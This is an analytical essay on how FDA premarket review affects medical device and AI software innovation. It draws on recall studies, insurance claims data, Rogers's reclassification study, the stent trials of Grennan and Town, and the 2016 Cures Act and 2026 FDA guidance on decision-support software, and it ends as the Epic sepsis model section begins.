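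Much of that gap may come from hardware. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software with a machine, against 2.1 percent of standalone software, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and some 30 other factors. For a typical device with no known safety reports, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. Their model may overcorrect because it also adjusts for reports of problems after launch, which a badly tested device would generate before a recall. The true effect of missing evidence is probably between the two studies' estimates.

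Recalls are a poor measure of harm. Many are corrections, such as a software patch or a new warning, that leave the product on the market, and the manufacturer usually starts them itself. Windecker and colleagues note that other makers may still use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate. A recall mainly shows that a company noticed a problem and dealt with it formally, which large companies may do more often. Publicly traded firms made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but had 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these firms to launch too fast. But public firms may also sell more scanners and have more staff tracking complaints, which would produce the same pattern.

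In Ren and colleagues' data, recalls and reports of problems often involved different devices. They searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either place. Of the 77 devices with reports, 56 had no recall. Some of this mismatch comes from searching by product name, which misses reports that use a different name.

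Software errors are also easy to overlook. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumor, no part has broken and nobody knows there is anything to report. Lee and colleagues could not count fixes that firms shipped as ordinary updates. None of these researchers divided recalls by the number of patients, so a recall rate of 2.1 percent for standalone software could mean that the software is safe or that few people use it.

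### A few products account for most paid use

The best evidence on use comes from insurance claims. American doctors bill with standard procedure codes, some of which are specific to AI software. Wu and colleagues' *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023) was the first large study of this kind, covering 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. By then the FDA had authorized more than 500 AI devices, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. Use was much more likely in high-income and metropolitan ZIP codes and in those with academic medical centers.

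Most of the coronary claims come from HeartFlow's software, which uses a CT scan of the heart to calculate how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. This can spare a patient an invasive test. The FDA authorized the software in 2016, and in 2018 it became the first AI software that Medicare paid for.

Later studies found fast growth in use and the same concentration. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied private insurance claims. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a 2025 study of radiologists who billed Medicare. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt, covers all of Medicare, including its private plans.

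| Source | Claims counted | 2018 | 2023 | Coronary test's share, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Private insurance | 335 | 6,939 | 75% |
| Morton | Radiologists' claims that Medicare paid | 424 | 17,014 | 91% |
| Manatt | All Medicare claims and encounters | 4,135 | 157,956 | largest, share not given |

The growth started from almost nothing. Of about 16 million eligible patients in Zhang and colleagues' data, 8,272, or about one in 1,900, received an AI service with its own code over six years. In Manatt's data, the second most used service, which screens heart tracings for signs of a weak heart, had almost 40,000 recipients, although its code dates only from 2023. Manatt thinks a single Mayo Clinic trial probably explains the high number. Minnesota, where Mayo has its headquarters, had nearly 13,000 recipients of AI services per million Medicare beneficiaries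 in 2023, compared with 136 in Vermont.

Use of the leading product was uneven as well. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, found that claims for HeartFlow's test rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022. Yet only 17 percent of the hospitals that performed the necessary heart scans billed for the test, and the median hospital that billed did so 30 times in five years. The top fifth accounted for two-thirds of all claims. Hospitals that used the test were larger and more often profitable. More than half of American hospitals did not perform the scans, so they would have had to invest in imaging before they could use the software.

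The most recent figures come from the data vendor Serif Health. In *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Pajerowski (2026) tracked 21 groups of AI services in a national sample of claims and found that the number of patients receiving them each month grew from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. About 1,000 clinicians and organizations billed for these services in a typical month of late 2025, while more than 200,000 provider organizations had negotiated prices with insurers for at least some of them.

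At least for private insurance, this comparison casts some doubt on the common view that AI tools go unused because insurers will not pay. But an insurer may list a price and still reject a claim, and a hospital may have a listed price for software it has never considered buying.

All of these studies leave out software without its own billing code, which is most of the FDA's list. A hospital may get AI with a new scanner or pay for a subscription out of its own budget, and neither produces an insurance claim. We therefore cannot use claims data to count how many of the thousand or more radiology devices doctors use every day. The data do show that separate payment, the income start-ups would most like to promise investors, went almost entirely to a few products.

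### Whether payment was the tighter limit

Medicare denied 52.6 percent of the 83,392 AI claims that radiologists submitted between 2018 and 2023, according to Morton. In 2023 alone, it denied 68 percent (36,572 of 53,586). Its payments over the six years totaled $8 million for all of radiology, the specialty in which most AI devices are sold. The researchers could not see why Medicare denied claims, so some denials may reflect billing mistakes or doubts about whether a patient needed the test.

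The coding system is part of the problem. By the end of 2024, only the retinal test and the coronary test had permanent billing codes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. Most other AI services with a code had a temporary one, and *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, notes that temporary codes do not guarantee payment and are slow to become permanent. IDx-DR got its code 33 months after authorization. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, has lobbied for a quicker route to payment for AI devices, according to AuntMinnie's *AdvaMed urges faster reimbursement pathway for AI-enabled medtech*. Firms may still think review does harm, but the lobbying shows that they see clearance alone as insufficient.

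Pear Therapeutics is the clearest case of a firm that passed review and still failed. Pear was founded in 2013 and made prescription smartphone apps that deliver behavioral therapy. In 2017 its app reSET, for substance use disorders, became the first of this kind to get FDA authorization, through the De Novo route. Two more of its apps later passed review, reSET-O for opioid use disorder and Somryst for insomnia. Pear raised $250 million, according to Rock Health's *Pear's dare*, and went public in 2021.

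In April 2023 Pear filed for bankruptcy and said it would lay off more than 90 percent of its staff, as Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core* reported. A judge approved the sale of its assets in four pieces for $6.05 million, when the company had $32 million of debt, according to BioWorld. Somryst, which had FDA clearance, sold for $3.9 million. Even allowing for the low prices typical of bankruptcy sales, an authorized product appears to be worth little when few insurers pay for it.

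For 2022, Pear forecast 35,000 to 45,000 prescriptions, an average price of $1,150 to $1,350, and revenue of $14 million to $16 million, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. If every prescription had brought in the average price, revenue would have been between $40 million and $61 million. The forecast therefore implied that about a quarter to two-fifths of prescriptions would be paid for, and that the rest would go unfilled or unpaid.

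Pear had its authorizations and the delay was over, so it had already met the regulator's part of the entry condition from the first section. The value of the market, *V*, was too low. A faster review would have brought Pear to the same small market sooner. In Vivo's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* reported that Medicare did not cover prescription apps, and the head of the industry's trade group said in the same article that Pear had struggled to get its products covered.

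Pear is one company, and payment may not be the whole explanation. Managed Healthcare Executive also reported that doctors and insurers were wary of the products themselves. If insurers refused to pay because they found the evidence unconvincing, then the FDA had asked for less proof than insurers wanted, and a stronger trial might have helped Pear. If they refused because their rules had no category for an app, no trial would have made much difference. FDA review may also have contributed less directly, because by seeking authorization to treat addiction, Pear committed itself to selling through doctors at something like a drug's price, while a wellness app can be sold directly to its users.

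### Two ways to read the record

A critic of the industry claim would say that review was too light to have stopped many products. The FDA authorized the devices even though the makers of a quarter of them stated that they had done no clinical performance study. The critic would add that the firms that failed after authorization did so because nobody paid for their products.

This argument's weakness is that it considers only authorized products. If the quicker 510(k) route pushed firms toward products that resemble existing ones, the authorized list would be full of thinly tested software, as it is, and would lack the more ambitious products that needed a trial. We would therefore expect to see thin evidence whether review deterred many products or almost none.

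A defender of the industry would argue instead that stricter evidence rules would have kept many more products off the market. Data on revenue and trial costs support this. Zink and colleagues found that traditional Medicare spent $18.2 million on HeartFlow's test from 2018 to 2022, while ASPE estimated that the clinical stage of developing a complex therapeutic device costs $32.1 million. The comparison is rough, since HeartFlow's test is diagnostic and private insurers pay for it too. But if the best-selling product earned so little from the largest insurer, few others could have paid for a large trial in advance.

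With review, the invented scan reader from the first section was worth $16.4 million and cost $15 million, a margin of only $1.4 million. If the FDA also required a trial that cost $5 million and took another year, the product's value would fall to $14.8 million and its cost would rise to $20 million, so the start-up would drop it. The company would go ahead only if the trial's results raised the value of the market from $25 million to about $34 million.

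The main disagreement is over whether good evidence raises sales that much, and there are only hints in the record. The first two products to reach 10,000 claims were not typical of the list. IDx had run a prospective trial, and cardiology societies had put HeartFlow's type of test into their guidelines. This fits Carpenter and colleagues' theory that proof creates demand, but two products are too few to rule out other explanations, such as HeartFlow's head start from having the earliest code.

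The two sides also count different things, and the number of devices doesn't show how much stricter rules help or harm patients. Stricter rules could remove hundreds of products from the list with little harm to patients, if doctors hardly used those products or the products did not work. They could also remove one product that would have saved many lives.

The FDA knows which firms withdrew a filing, and which asked for advice, learned that they would need a trial and never came back. If it published how many there were for each type of product, we could see how much regulation deterred firms. Hospital purchasing records would show how often doctors use software that has no billing code. Linking data on use to clinical evidence would show whether products with good trials sell better, and so whether extra sales would cover part of the cost of an evidence rule.

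Researchers also need to compare the care of patients whose doctors adopt a tool with the care of those whose doctors do not. In one such study, Zink, Neprash and Chernew found that clinicians who adopted HeartFlow's test moved away from invasive testing, as Zink explains in an interview in NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Patients would probably welcome that change, but it does not show that they lived longer.

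The most direct test would be a rule that raised the evidence required for some types of device but not for similar types. In the US rule changes that researchers have studied most closely, the FDA lowered its requirements instead.

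## What happened when the FDA lowered requirements for whole device types

Once the FDA thinks it understands the risks of a type of device, it can move the whole type into a lower class, with lighter rules for every manufacturer. Rogers collected these reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and followed the device types afterwards. The study is the strongest evidence we have on whether premarket review holds back innovation, though nearly all the products are hardware.

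The FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, so makers could file a 510(k) instead of running the trials that a PMA normally requires. These included daily-wear contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography systems. In 1996 and 1998 the agency also moved many Class II types to Class I, which removed the 510(k) requirement. These were mostly simpler products, such as hospital beds, ventilator tubing and basic blood tests.

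### How the comparison works

If a regulator relaxes its rules just as a technology is taking off, the growth that follows would have happened anyway. Rogers argues that the timing was close to arbitrary. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. It chose the device types for the 1996 change partly by their past injuries and deaths, using a cutoff it had not disclosed. Rogers also left out 17 types that companies or trade groups had petitioned the FDA to move. Patenting in those 17 types jumped in the year of the announcement and later rose more than twice as much as in the others, as one would expect if firms ask for lighter rules when they have something ready to sell.

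For each reclassified type, Rogers built a separate data set containing that type and a group of control types, year by year. He then stacked the data sets and estimated one equation across them:

$$Y_{c,t,r} = \gamma_{c,r} + \gamma_{t,r} + \beta \cdot \text{Reclassified}_{c,t,r} + \varepsilon_{c,t,r}$$

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the number of patents filed for device type *c* in year *t*, in the data set for reclassification *r*. The first γ accounts for permanent differences between device types, and the second accounts for changes shared by all the types in that data set in a given year. The coefficient β is the extra change in the reclassified type, and ε is noise. To use invented numbers, if patents for a reclassified type rise from 8 to 22 a year while patents for its controls rise from 8 to 10, β is 12. Keeping the data sets separate avoids a bias in simpler versions of the method,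 which can use already reclassified types as controls for types reclassified later.

Rogers used three sets of controls. The first contains closely related device types, such as conventional mammography machines for comparison with digital ones. These face a similar market, and although the rule change could have affected them too, he found no sign that it did. The second contains types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. The third, which he preferred, matches each reclassified type with two never-reclassified types that had similar patenting and entry in the previous five years.

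Over the ten years before reclassification, the treated device types and their matched controls followed similar trends. This is the main check available in this kind of study, but the Class III group has only twelve types, so a modest earlier trend could go undetected. Evidence of this quality is rare. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delay under Europe's new device rules reduces innovation was based largely on companies' own reports until 2026.

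The outcome data come from four main sources: FDA submissions, 1.2 million patents that Rogers matched to device types by keyword, private insurance claims from 1996 to 2013, and the FDA's database of adverse event reports. The table shows his estimates relative to the matched controls. "Before" is the yearly average per device type in the five years before the change, and an asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

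| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62* | 16.46 | +10.35 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00* | no data after the move | no data after the move |
| First-time firms submitting | 0.07 | +0.42* | no data after the move | no data after the move |
| New firms patenting | 3.87 | +6.36* | 7.45 | +5.38* |
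| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

### From Class III to Class II

After the FDA lowered requirements, patent filings rose by about 140 percent and device submissions by about 315 percent. Entry by firms that had never filed with the FDA rose by 600 percent, but from a low base. A first-time firm had submitted a device of a given type about once every 14 years, and after the change one did so about once every two years. Across all twelve types, the increase was roughly five more new firms a year.

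The estimates depend somewhat on the method. A model that estimates percentage changes directly gives an increase in patents of about 80 percent. Rogers used a language model to discard patents that did not describe a device, because his keyword search had also picked up drugs and other complementary products. Among the remaining patents, the increase was about 155 percent.

Submissions jumped at once, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early submissions were for products that companies had already developed and shelved, or were already selling in Europe. The old rules had delayed or diverted these products but had not prevented their invention. The gradual rise in patents looks more like new research that firms had not thought worth starting under the old rules, and it is about as close as anyone has come to measuring this deterrent effect.

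Submissions rose most among firms with little regulatory experience, by about 850 percent in the quarter of firms that had spent the least time in FDA review, compared with about 50 percent in the most experienced quarter. Rogers also looked up 20 companies that began submitting spinal implants after the 2008 change, to check whether they were subsidiaries of big manufacturers. Only one was, and the median founding year was 2011.

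This result does not contradict Carpenter and colleagues' theory that unknown firms benefit from a regulator's approval, because the devices still went through 510(k) review, which gave buyers some assurance from the FDA. The result shows that, for new firms, the burden of a full PMA outweighed the benefit of its extra credibility. It leaves open whether they would do better with no review at all.

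Serious adverse events overall rose by a statistically insignificant amount, which is the result usually cited, but reported hospitalizations rose from about one every four years per device type to about three a year. That increase is significant against the matched controls and, with an alternative estimator, against all three control groups. More companies were selling more devices, so reports would have risen even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers could not adjust for this because he could link only three of the twelve types to medical procedures.

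For a move from Class III to Class II, he put the yearly value of the extra patents at $32 million per device type and the cost of the extra deaths and hospital stays at $10.9 million. The benefit ranges from about $21 million to $52 million and the cost from below zero to $24 million, so the cost would exceed the benefit if the benefit were near the bottom of its range and the cost near the top.

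### From Class II to Class I

Removing the 510(k) requirement had a smaller effect. Compared with the matched controls, the number of new firms patenting rose by 72 percent and patents rose by 62 percent, though the increase in patents could easily be chance. Neither increase is statistically significant in the model that estimates percentage changes, and both are close to zero against the other two control groups. The evidence that light review of moderate-risk devices suppresses innovation is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence about PMA.

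Rogers also reports that the price of medical procedures using the reclassified devices fell by 32 percent, but the underlying estimate is a fall of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27 percent. It comes from 15 device types, including hospital beds, heat packs and several blood tests, that a language model linked to billing codes. When human coders made the links, the fall was about 13 percent. The claims data start in 1996, which leaves at most two years before reclassification to check whether prices were already diverging.

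The price result also changed between versions of the study. A Cato Institute brief on the February 2023 version reported that prices fell 40 percent after moves from Class III to Class II, based on claims from one university hospital system. The December 2025 version uses national claims and shows no measurable effect of those moves on prices. The estimate for first-time firms also fell, from a tenfold increase to a 600 percent increase. The finding that a move out of Class III brings in many more firms and patents has held through these revisions, so it deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

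Surprisingly, safety seems to have improved after the FDA stopped reviewing these devices. Rogers estimates that reported hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than he would otherwise have expected. The raw estimate, a fall of 1.77 a year, exceeds the base of 0.14 because it is measured against controls whose reports were rising. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first of these moves took effect, which probably inflates the early drop, but reports from other sources also fell. Starting about seven years after the change, recalls were about half the level of the controls'.

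### Why less review might not mean less safety

Rogers offers two explanations. The first is legal liability. In the early 1990s, a company whose device had passed FDA review could often use that fact to block injury claims under state law. A Class I device had no such protection, so a company that left Class II had more to lose in court from a dangerous product. Large firms should respond most, because a small firm can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy, and they did. The probability that a large firm patented a safety improvement more than doubled, and serious events fell less among small firms.

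Rogers's second test is a 2015 reclassification of more than 200 Class II device types, most of which had already lost their legal protection. He found no change in serious events or recalls, which fits the idea that liability caused the earlier gains. The number of new firms patenting in these types nearly doubled within two years. This result may be more useful for software policy, since entry rose with no measurable change in safety and no shift in liability.

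The timing of the legal change is a problem for the liability explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from liability in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Device types that stayed in Class II therefore lost much of that protection at about the same time as the types that moved to Class I in 1996, and before the 1998 group moved. If liability were the cause, the gap between the types that moved and the Class II controls should have been small. Rogers's results for large and small firms still need an explanation, but his evidence for liability is suggestive at best.

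The second explanation is that the technology had matured. Tests before sale reveal a lot when a technology is new and nobody knows how it fails, but they reveal less once engineers have written the known failures into standards. Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and estimated how the effect of reclassification on safety varied with the type's age. He measured safety by the share of adverse event reports that were serious, which is less sensitive to growing sales than a raw count. The estimated effect changes from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II and 63 years for moves from Class II to I.

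More than 80 percent of current Class III types are older than the first threshold, which Rogers takes as a sign that many could safely move to a lower class. The 30-year figure comes from a straight line fitted to data on 25 device types, and he had to include petitioned cases to get that many. The analysis is reasonable evidence that older types are safer candidates for a lower class, but a regulator should not treat 30 years as a cutoff.

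### Unwritten standards and the first firm in line

When the FDA moves a device type to Class II, it lowers the requirements and typically also publishes "special controls", which are rules specific to that type, such as particular tests. Some of the new entry may therefore come from firms knowing more clearly what the FDA wants. Rogers's design cannot separate this effect from that of the lower requirements.

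Stern's work on high-risk devices, mainly cardiovascular ones, suggests that the written standard matters a good deal. Her paper *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that technological novelty explained little of why the first device of each type waited longer for approval than later ones. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. The FDA first approved one in 1983, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. Those versions were still delayed, although the agency had 15 years' experience with defibrillators.

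Drug-eluting stents, small mesh tubes coated with medicine that hold arteries open, first reached the FDA in 2002, before anyone had settled what evidence an application should contain. The agency published its criteria in 2008, after it had received applications for five such stents and approved four, according to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015). Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for nine device types fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance.

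The FDA tends to write guidance after it has seen several applications, so some of that drop may come from reviewers' experience. The evidence from defibrillators suggests that experience doesn't explain all of it. If Stern is right, a regulator can recover much of the lost time by publishing its criteria early, without asking for less evidence. That would help small firms most, since they are less likely to go first. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes the same pattern across industries, where unsettled rules discourage investment even when they are not especially burdensome.

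### What the trials were worth

Rogers's cost-benefit calculation gives no value to the information that review produces about whether a device works. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to measure that value using data on coronary stents sold between 2004 and 2013. At the time, European certifiers checked a stent's safety and basic performance, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomized trial.

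The American rule left patients with fewer stents to choose from and a longer wait for new ones. The average number of stents on the market was 11 in the United States and 39 in Europe. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later on average, and drug-eluting ones 17 months later. But American doctors knew more about the stents they used. The median stent entering the US market had been through trials with 1,313 patients in total, against 280 for a stent entering the European market, and only a fifth of the European group had published trials.

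Some stents sold in Europe were going through American trials at the same time, which let Grennan and Town see how trial results affected demand in a market that had not required them. They tracked monthly purchases in several hundred hospitals. Use of the stents in American trials became steadier and rose over time, as one would expect if doctors were becoming surer of the product. Use of the other stents did not become steadier or rise. Use of the two groups was equally volatile at launch, so it is unlikely that the trials just selected products that doctors had less to learn about.

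Grennan and Town then estimated a model of demand to find how much testing is best. Total benefit was highest with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and the American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe also benefited from American trials. If the United States had tested as little as Europe did, European patients and firms would have been 6.4 percent worse off.

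This is strong evidence that a costly review can be worthwhile, but Grennan and Town did not consider how testing rules affect earlier stages of innovation. Rogers found a large effect at that stage but did not put a value on the information that testing produces. Combining the two results would require estimates of both effects for the same devices, which nobody has. I read the two studies as suggesting that trials are worthwhile where doctors cannot otherwise tell good products from bad ones, and that their value falls as a device type matures.

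Firms still launch most high-risk devices abroad first. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* found that 184 of 230 such devices approved by the FDA from 2013 to 2023 had launched in another country before the United States.

In *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, the median FDA review took just under a year, and was almost exactly as long for devices that launched first abroad as for those that launched first in the United States. Review speed therefore doesn't explain where firms chose to launch first. The evidence they must collect before filing is a more likely reason.

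### Who brings software-driven devices to market

None of this work singles out software. The FDA does not record which devices contain it, so Foroughi and Stern (2019), in *Who drives digital innovation?*, identified digital devices by analyzing the text of public summaries for more than 35,000 devices that reached the American market from 2002 to 2016. They then looked at which firms had made the digital devices.

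Experience and location best predicted whether a firm would bring out a digital device. A firm was more likely to do so if it had already sold digital devices in the same medical specialty, and if it was based in a region where other firms had that expertise. Funding mattered less, and a firm outside such a region would have needed roughly ten times the venture capital to make up for its location. Publicly listed firms tended to bring out durable equipment such as ultrasound machines, while venture-backed firms tended to bring out devices for a single patient, such as insulin pumps.

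Foroughi and Stern's result does not prove that regulation protects incumbents, even though Rogers found that inexperienced firms gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules. Foroughi and Stern compared firms that all faced the same device law, so their study cannot show what any of them would have done under a different one. Experienced firms may know how to deal with the FDA, or they may have better engineers, more data and hospitals that already buy from them. The sample also contains only products that reached the market, and it counts any device that relies on software as "digital", so an ultrasound machine counts as much as a program that reads its images. The pattern may have changed since, because by Lee and Youn's count start-ups have received most AI-enabled authorizations.

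### How far the results carry over to software

The largest effects in Rogers's study come from moving device types from Class III to Class II, a step that software rarely needs because very few AI-enabled devices go through premarket approval. All twelve types that moved existed before 1997, when the De Novo route opened. A new kind of moderate-risk software can now use that route to go straight into Class II. For most medical software, the more relevant change would be dropping the 510(k) requirement, for which the evidence of more innovation is weakest.

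The reclassified types were also established ones. Software that measures an organ on a scan may be comparable to them, but software that makes a treatment recommendation nobody has automated before is closer to the first drug-eluting stent, so Stern's and Grennan and Town's results are a better guide for it.

Patents are also a poor measure of software innovation. Software firms often rely on secrecy, data and speed instead, and a keyword search for the name of a device type will miss a patent on a general method for analyzing images. Foroughi and Stern counted products partly for this reason. But once a device type moves to Class I, its makers no longer file submissions, so researchers lose the product count for the period they want to study.

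The two safety explanations apply poorly to medical software. Thirty years of use can show how a contact lens fails, but a program that is retrained every year may fail in new ways each time, so the age of the device type is weaker evidence about the current product. Liability works only if injured patients can discover the cause, which is hard when the error is a missed finding. Start-ups with few assets also have little to lose in court. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers with money at stake would check their products. That could work for software if insurers could price the risk, which is hard without data on use.

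The effect could, however, be larger for software than for hardware, because compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of a product that is cheap to build. In the invented example from the first section, review added $3 million to a development cost of $12 million. For a program that costs $3 million to write, the same review would double the cost. Software is also easier to monitor after sale than a stent, because it can log every result it gives. Grennan and Town estimated that total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent if doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost. They meant this as an extreme case, which was unattainable for stents because nobody systematically linked the stents doctors implanted to patients' outcomes. A hospital that linked a program's logs to its patients' later diagnoses could get closer to it.

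## Software that Congress and the FDA took out of review

Reclassification makes review lighter, but the product is still a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, went further by changing the legal definition of a device to exclude several kinds of software, so their makers file nothing with the FDA. The bill passed with broad support, by 392 to 26 in the House and 94 to 5 in the Senate, according to Sarata's *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)* (2016).

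### What the Act excluded

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, sort the exclusions into five categories:

- software for running a health care facility, such as scheduling or billing
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease
- electronic patient records
- software that stores, transfers, converts or displays medical data
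- some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations

Decision support is the disputed category, because it can come close to practicing medicine. It escapes the device definition only if it meets four conditions, which the agency sets out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
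2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results, published studies or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Three-quarters of the FDA's AI list is for radiology, so the condition on images keeps most of the list under review. The FDA's examples of software that counts as a device include products like HeartFlow's coronary test. Excluded products typically warn about drug interactions, give reminders that a patient is due for screening, or list treatment options from guidelines.

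The condition on independent review makes a product's legal status depend partly on what its maker discloses. The FDA describes two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, that rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated. Only the depression program is a device, because it does not give the doctor the full study reports or point out the closest matches, as the cancer program does. Another FDA example is software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot see which facts led to the suggestion or whether the maker tested the software on separate data.

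A maker can therefore avoid review by disclosing the basis for its software's recommendations, which is an unusual incentive for a regulator to offer. The disclosure helps only if doctors use it. The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and for that reason treats software for urgent decisions as a device no matter how much its maker discloses.

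### How the boundary moved

The Act left the FDA to interpret these conditions, which took nearly six years. The agency issued drafts in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, in which it interpreted the exclusion narrowly. It counted software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Many observers thought this went beyond what Congress intended, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt reports a complaint that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even where medical guidelines recommended a single best treatment.

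In January 2025 the FDA rejected a petition challenging its reading. On January 6, 2026, it issued new guidance without a request for public comment, loosening some of the positions it had defended, as the National Law Review points out. The agency reissued the guidance with a small correction on January 29. FDA Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation."

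The table compares the two versions for software that meets the other conditions except where the example itself breaks them.

| What the software does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several treatment options from a patient's records | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends one treatment, where only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules |
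| Estimates the risk of future heart trouble from routine data | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |
| Looks for a tumor on a scan | Device | Device |

The FDA said that it would leave the products in the second and third rows alone, not that Congress had excluded them. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency can therefore reverse that decision. The new boundary is also unclear. A program that predicts heart trouble at some unspecified future time needs no clearance, while one that predicts it within 24 hours does, and the FDA gives no cutoff in between. Covington adds that the agency never explains how a developer should decide whether only one option is "clinically appropriate."

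The FDA revised its policy on wellness products on the same day. It had earlier warned WHOOP, a maker of wearable sensors, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Under the 2026 policy, a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if its maker intends the results only for wellness, makes no disease claims, and does not present it as a substitute for a cleared device. The product may suggest seeing a doctor but may not tell the user that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people.

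This is the diversion into wellness products described in the first section, now with the FDA's written consent.

### The exemption the FDA refused

Three months later the FDA declined to go further. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software in more than 40 countries, had petitioned the agency in October 2025 to partly exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The four types were software that detects suspicious findings, software that helps diagnose them, software that does both, and software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue.

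Under the conditions in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a company with one earlier clearance for a related product could have launched others without review, provided it monitored them after sale, trained users and disclosed how they worked. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that the FDA already applied much the same special controls to the detection and diagnosis types and had granted partial exemptions in 2018.

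Harrison.ai's main argument, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, was about access. The company says that AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of what is routine in Europe and Asia-Pacific, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It describes tools that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while its own American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and head scans.

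That difference is rare evidence that review may have limited some products, but it does not show how many of the other findings the software detects reliably. The 1 percent figure is also weak evidence against the FDA, because Medicare's frequent denials of radiology AI claims could help explain it.

The petition received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. RSNA, the radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover much more than small updates and would let entirely new products, including ones built on new kinds of models, into clinics without review.

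The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports three main reasons for the denial. First, one clearance does not show that a company can develop a different product well, since the data and the testing methods change with the task. Second, radiologists cannot reliably catch the software's errors by looking at the image. In a screening mammogram, for example, often only a biopsy can show whether a flagged spot is cancer. Third, the petition gave the FDA no way to judge each company's monitoring plan.

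The agency supported the first reason by reporting that, over several years, it had put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai cites the same number as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. The holds were useful if they led companies to find and fix real faults, but they were mostly delay if companies only reworked their statistics and left the software unchanged. The FDA could settle this by publishing what changed between the first submission and the clearance. Harrison.ai also asks the agency to track how often companies drop findings from a product in response to its questions, which would help measure deterrence.

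If the FDA had agreed, researchers would have had a natural experiment on software. Rogers's evidence on hardware gives only weak reason to expect that the change would have raised innovation much.

### The Epic sepsis model

Software that spread without review gives some idea of what review might have caught. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that uses data in those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though no regulator had checked its accuracy.

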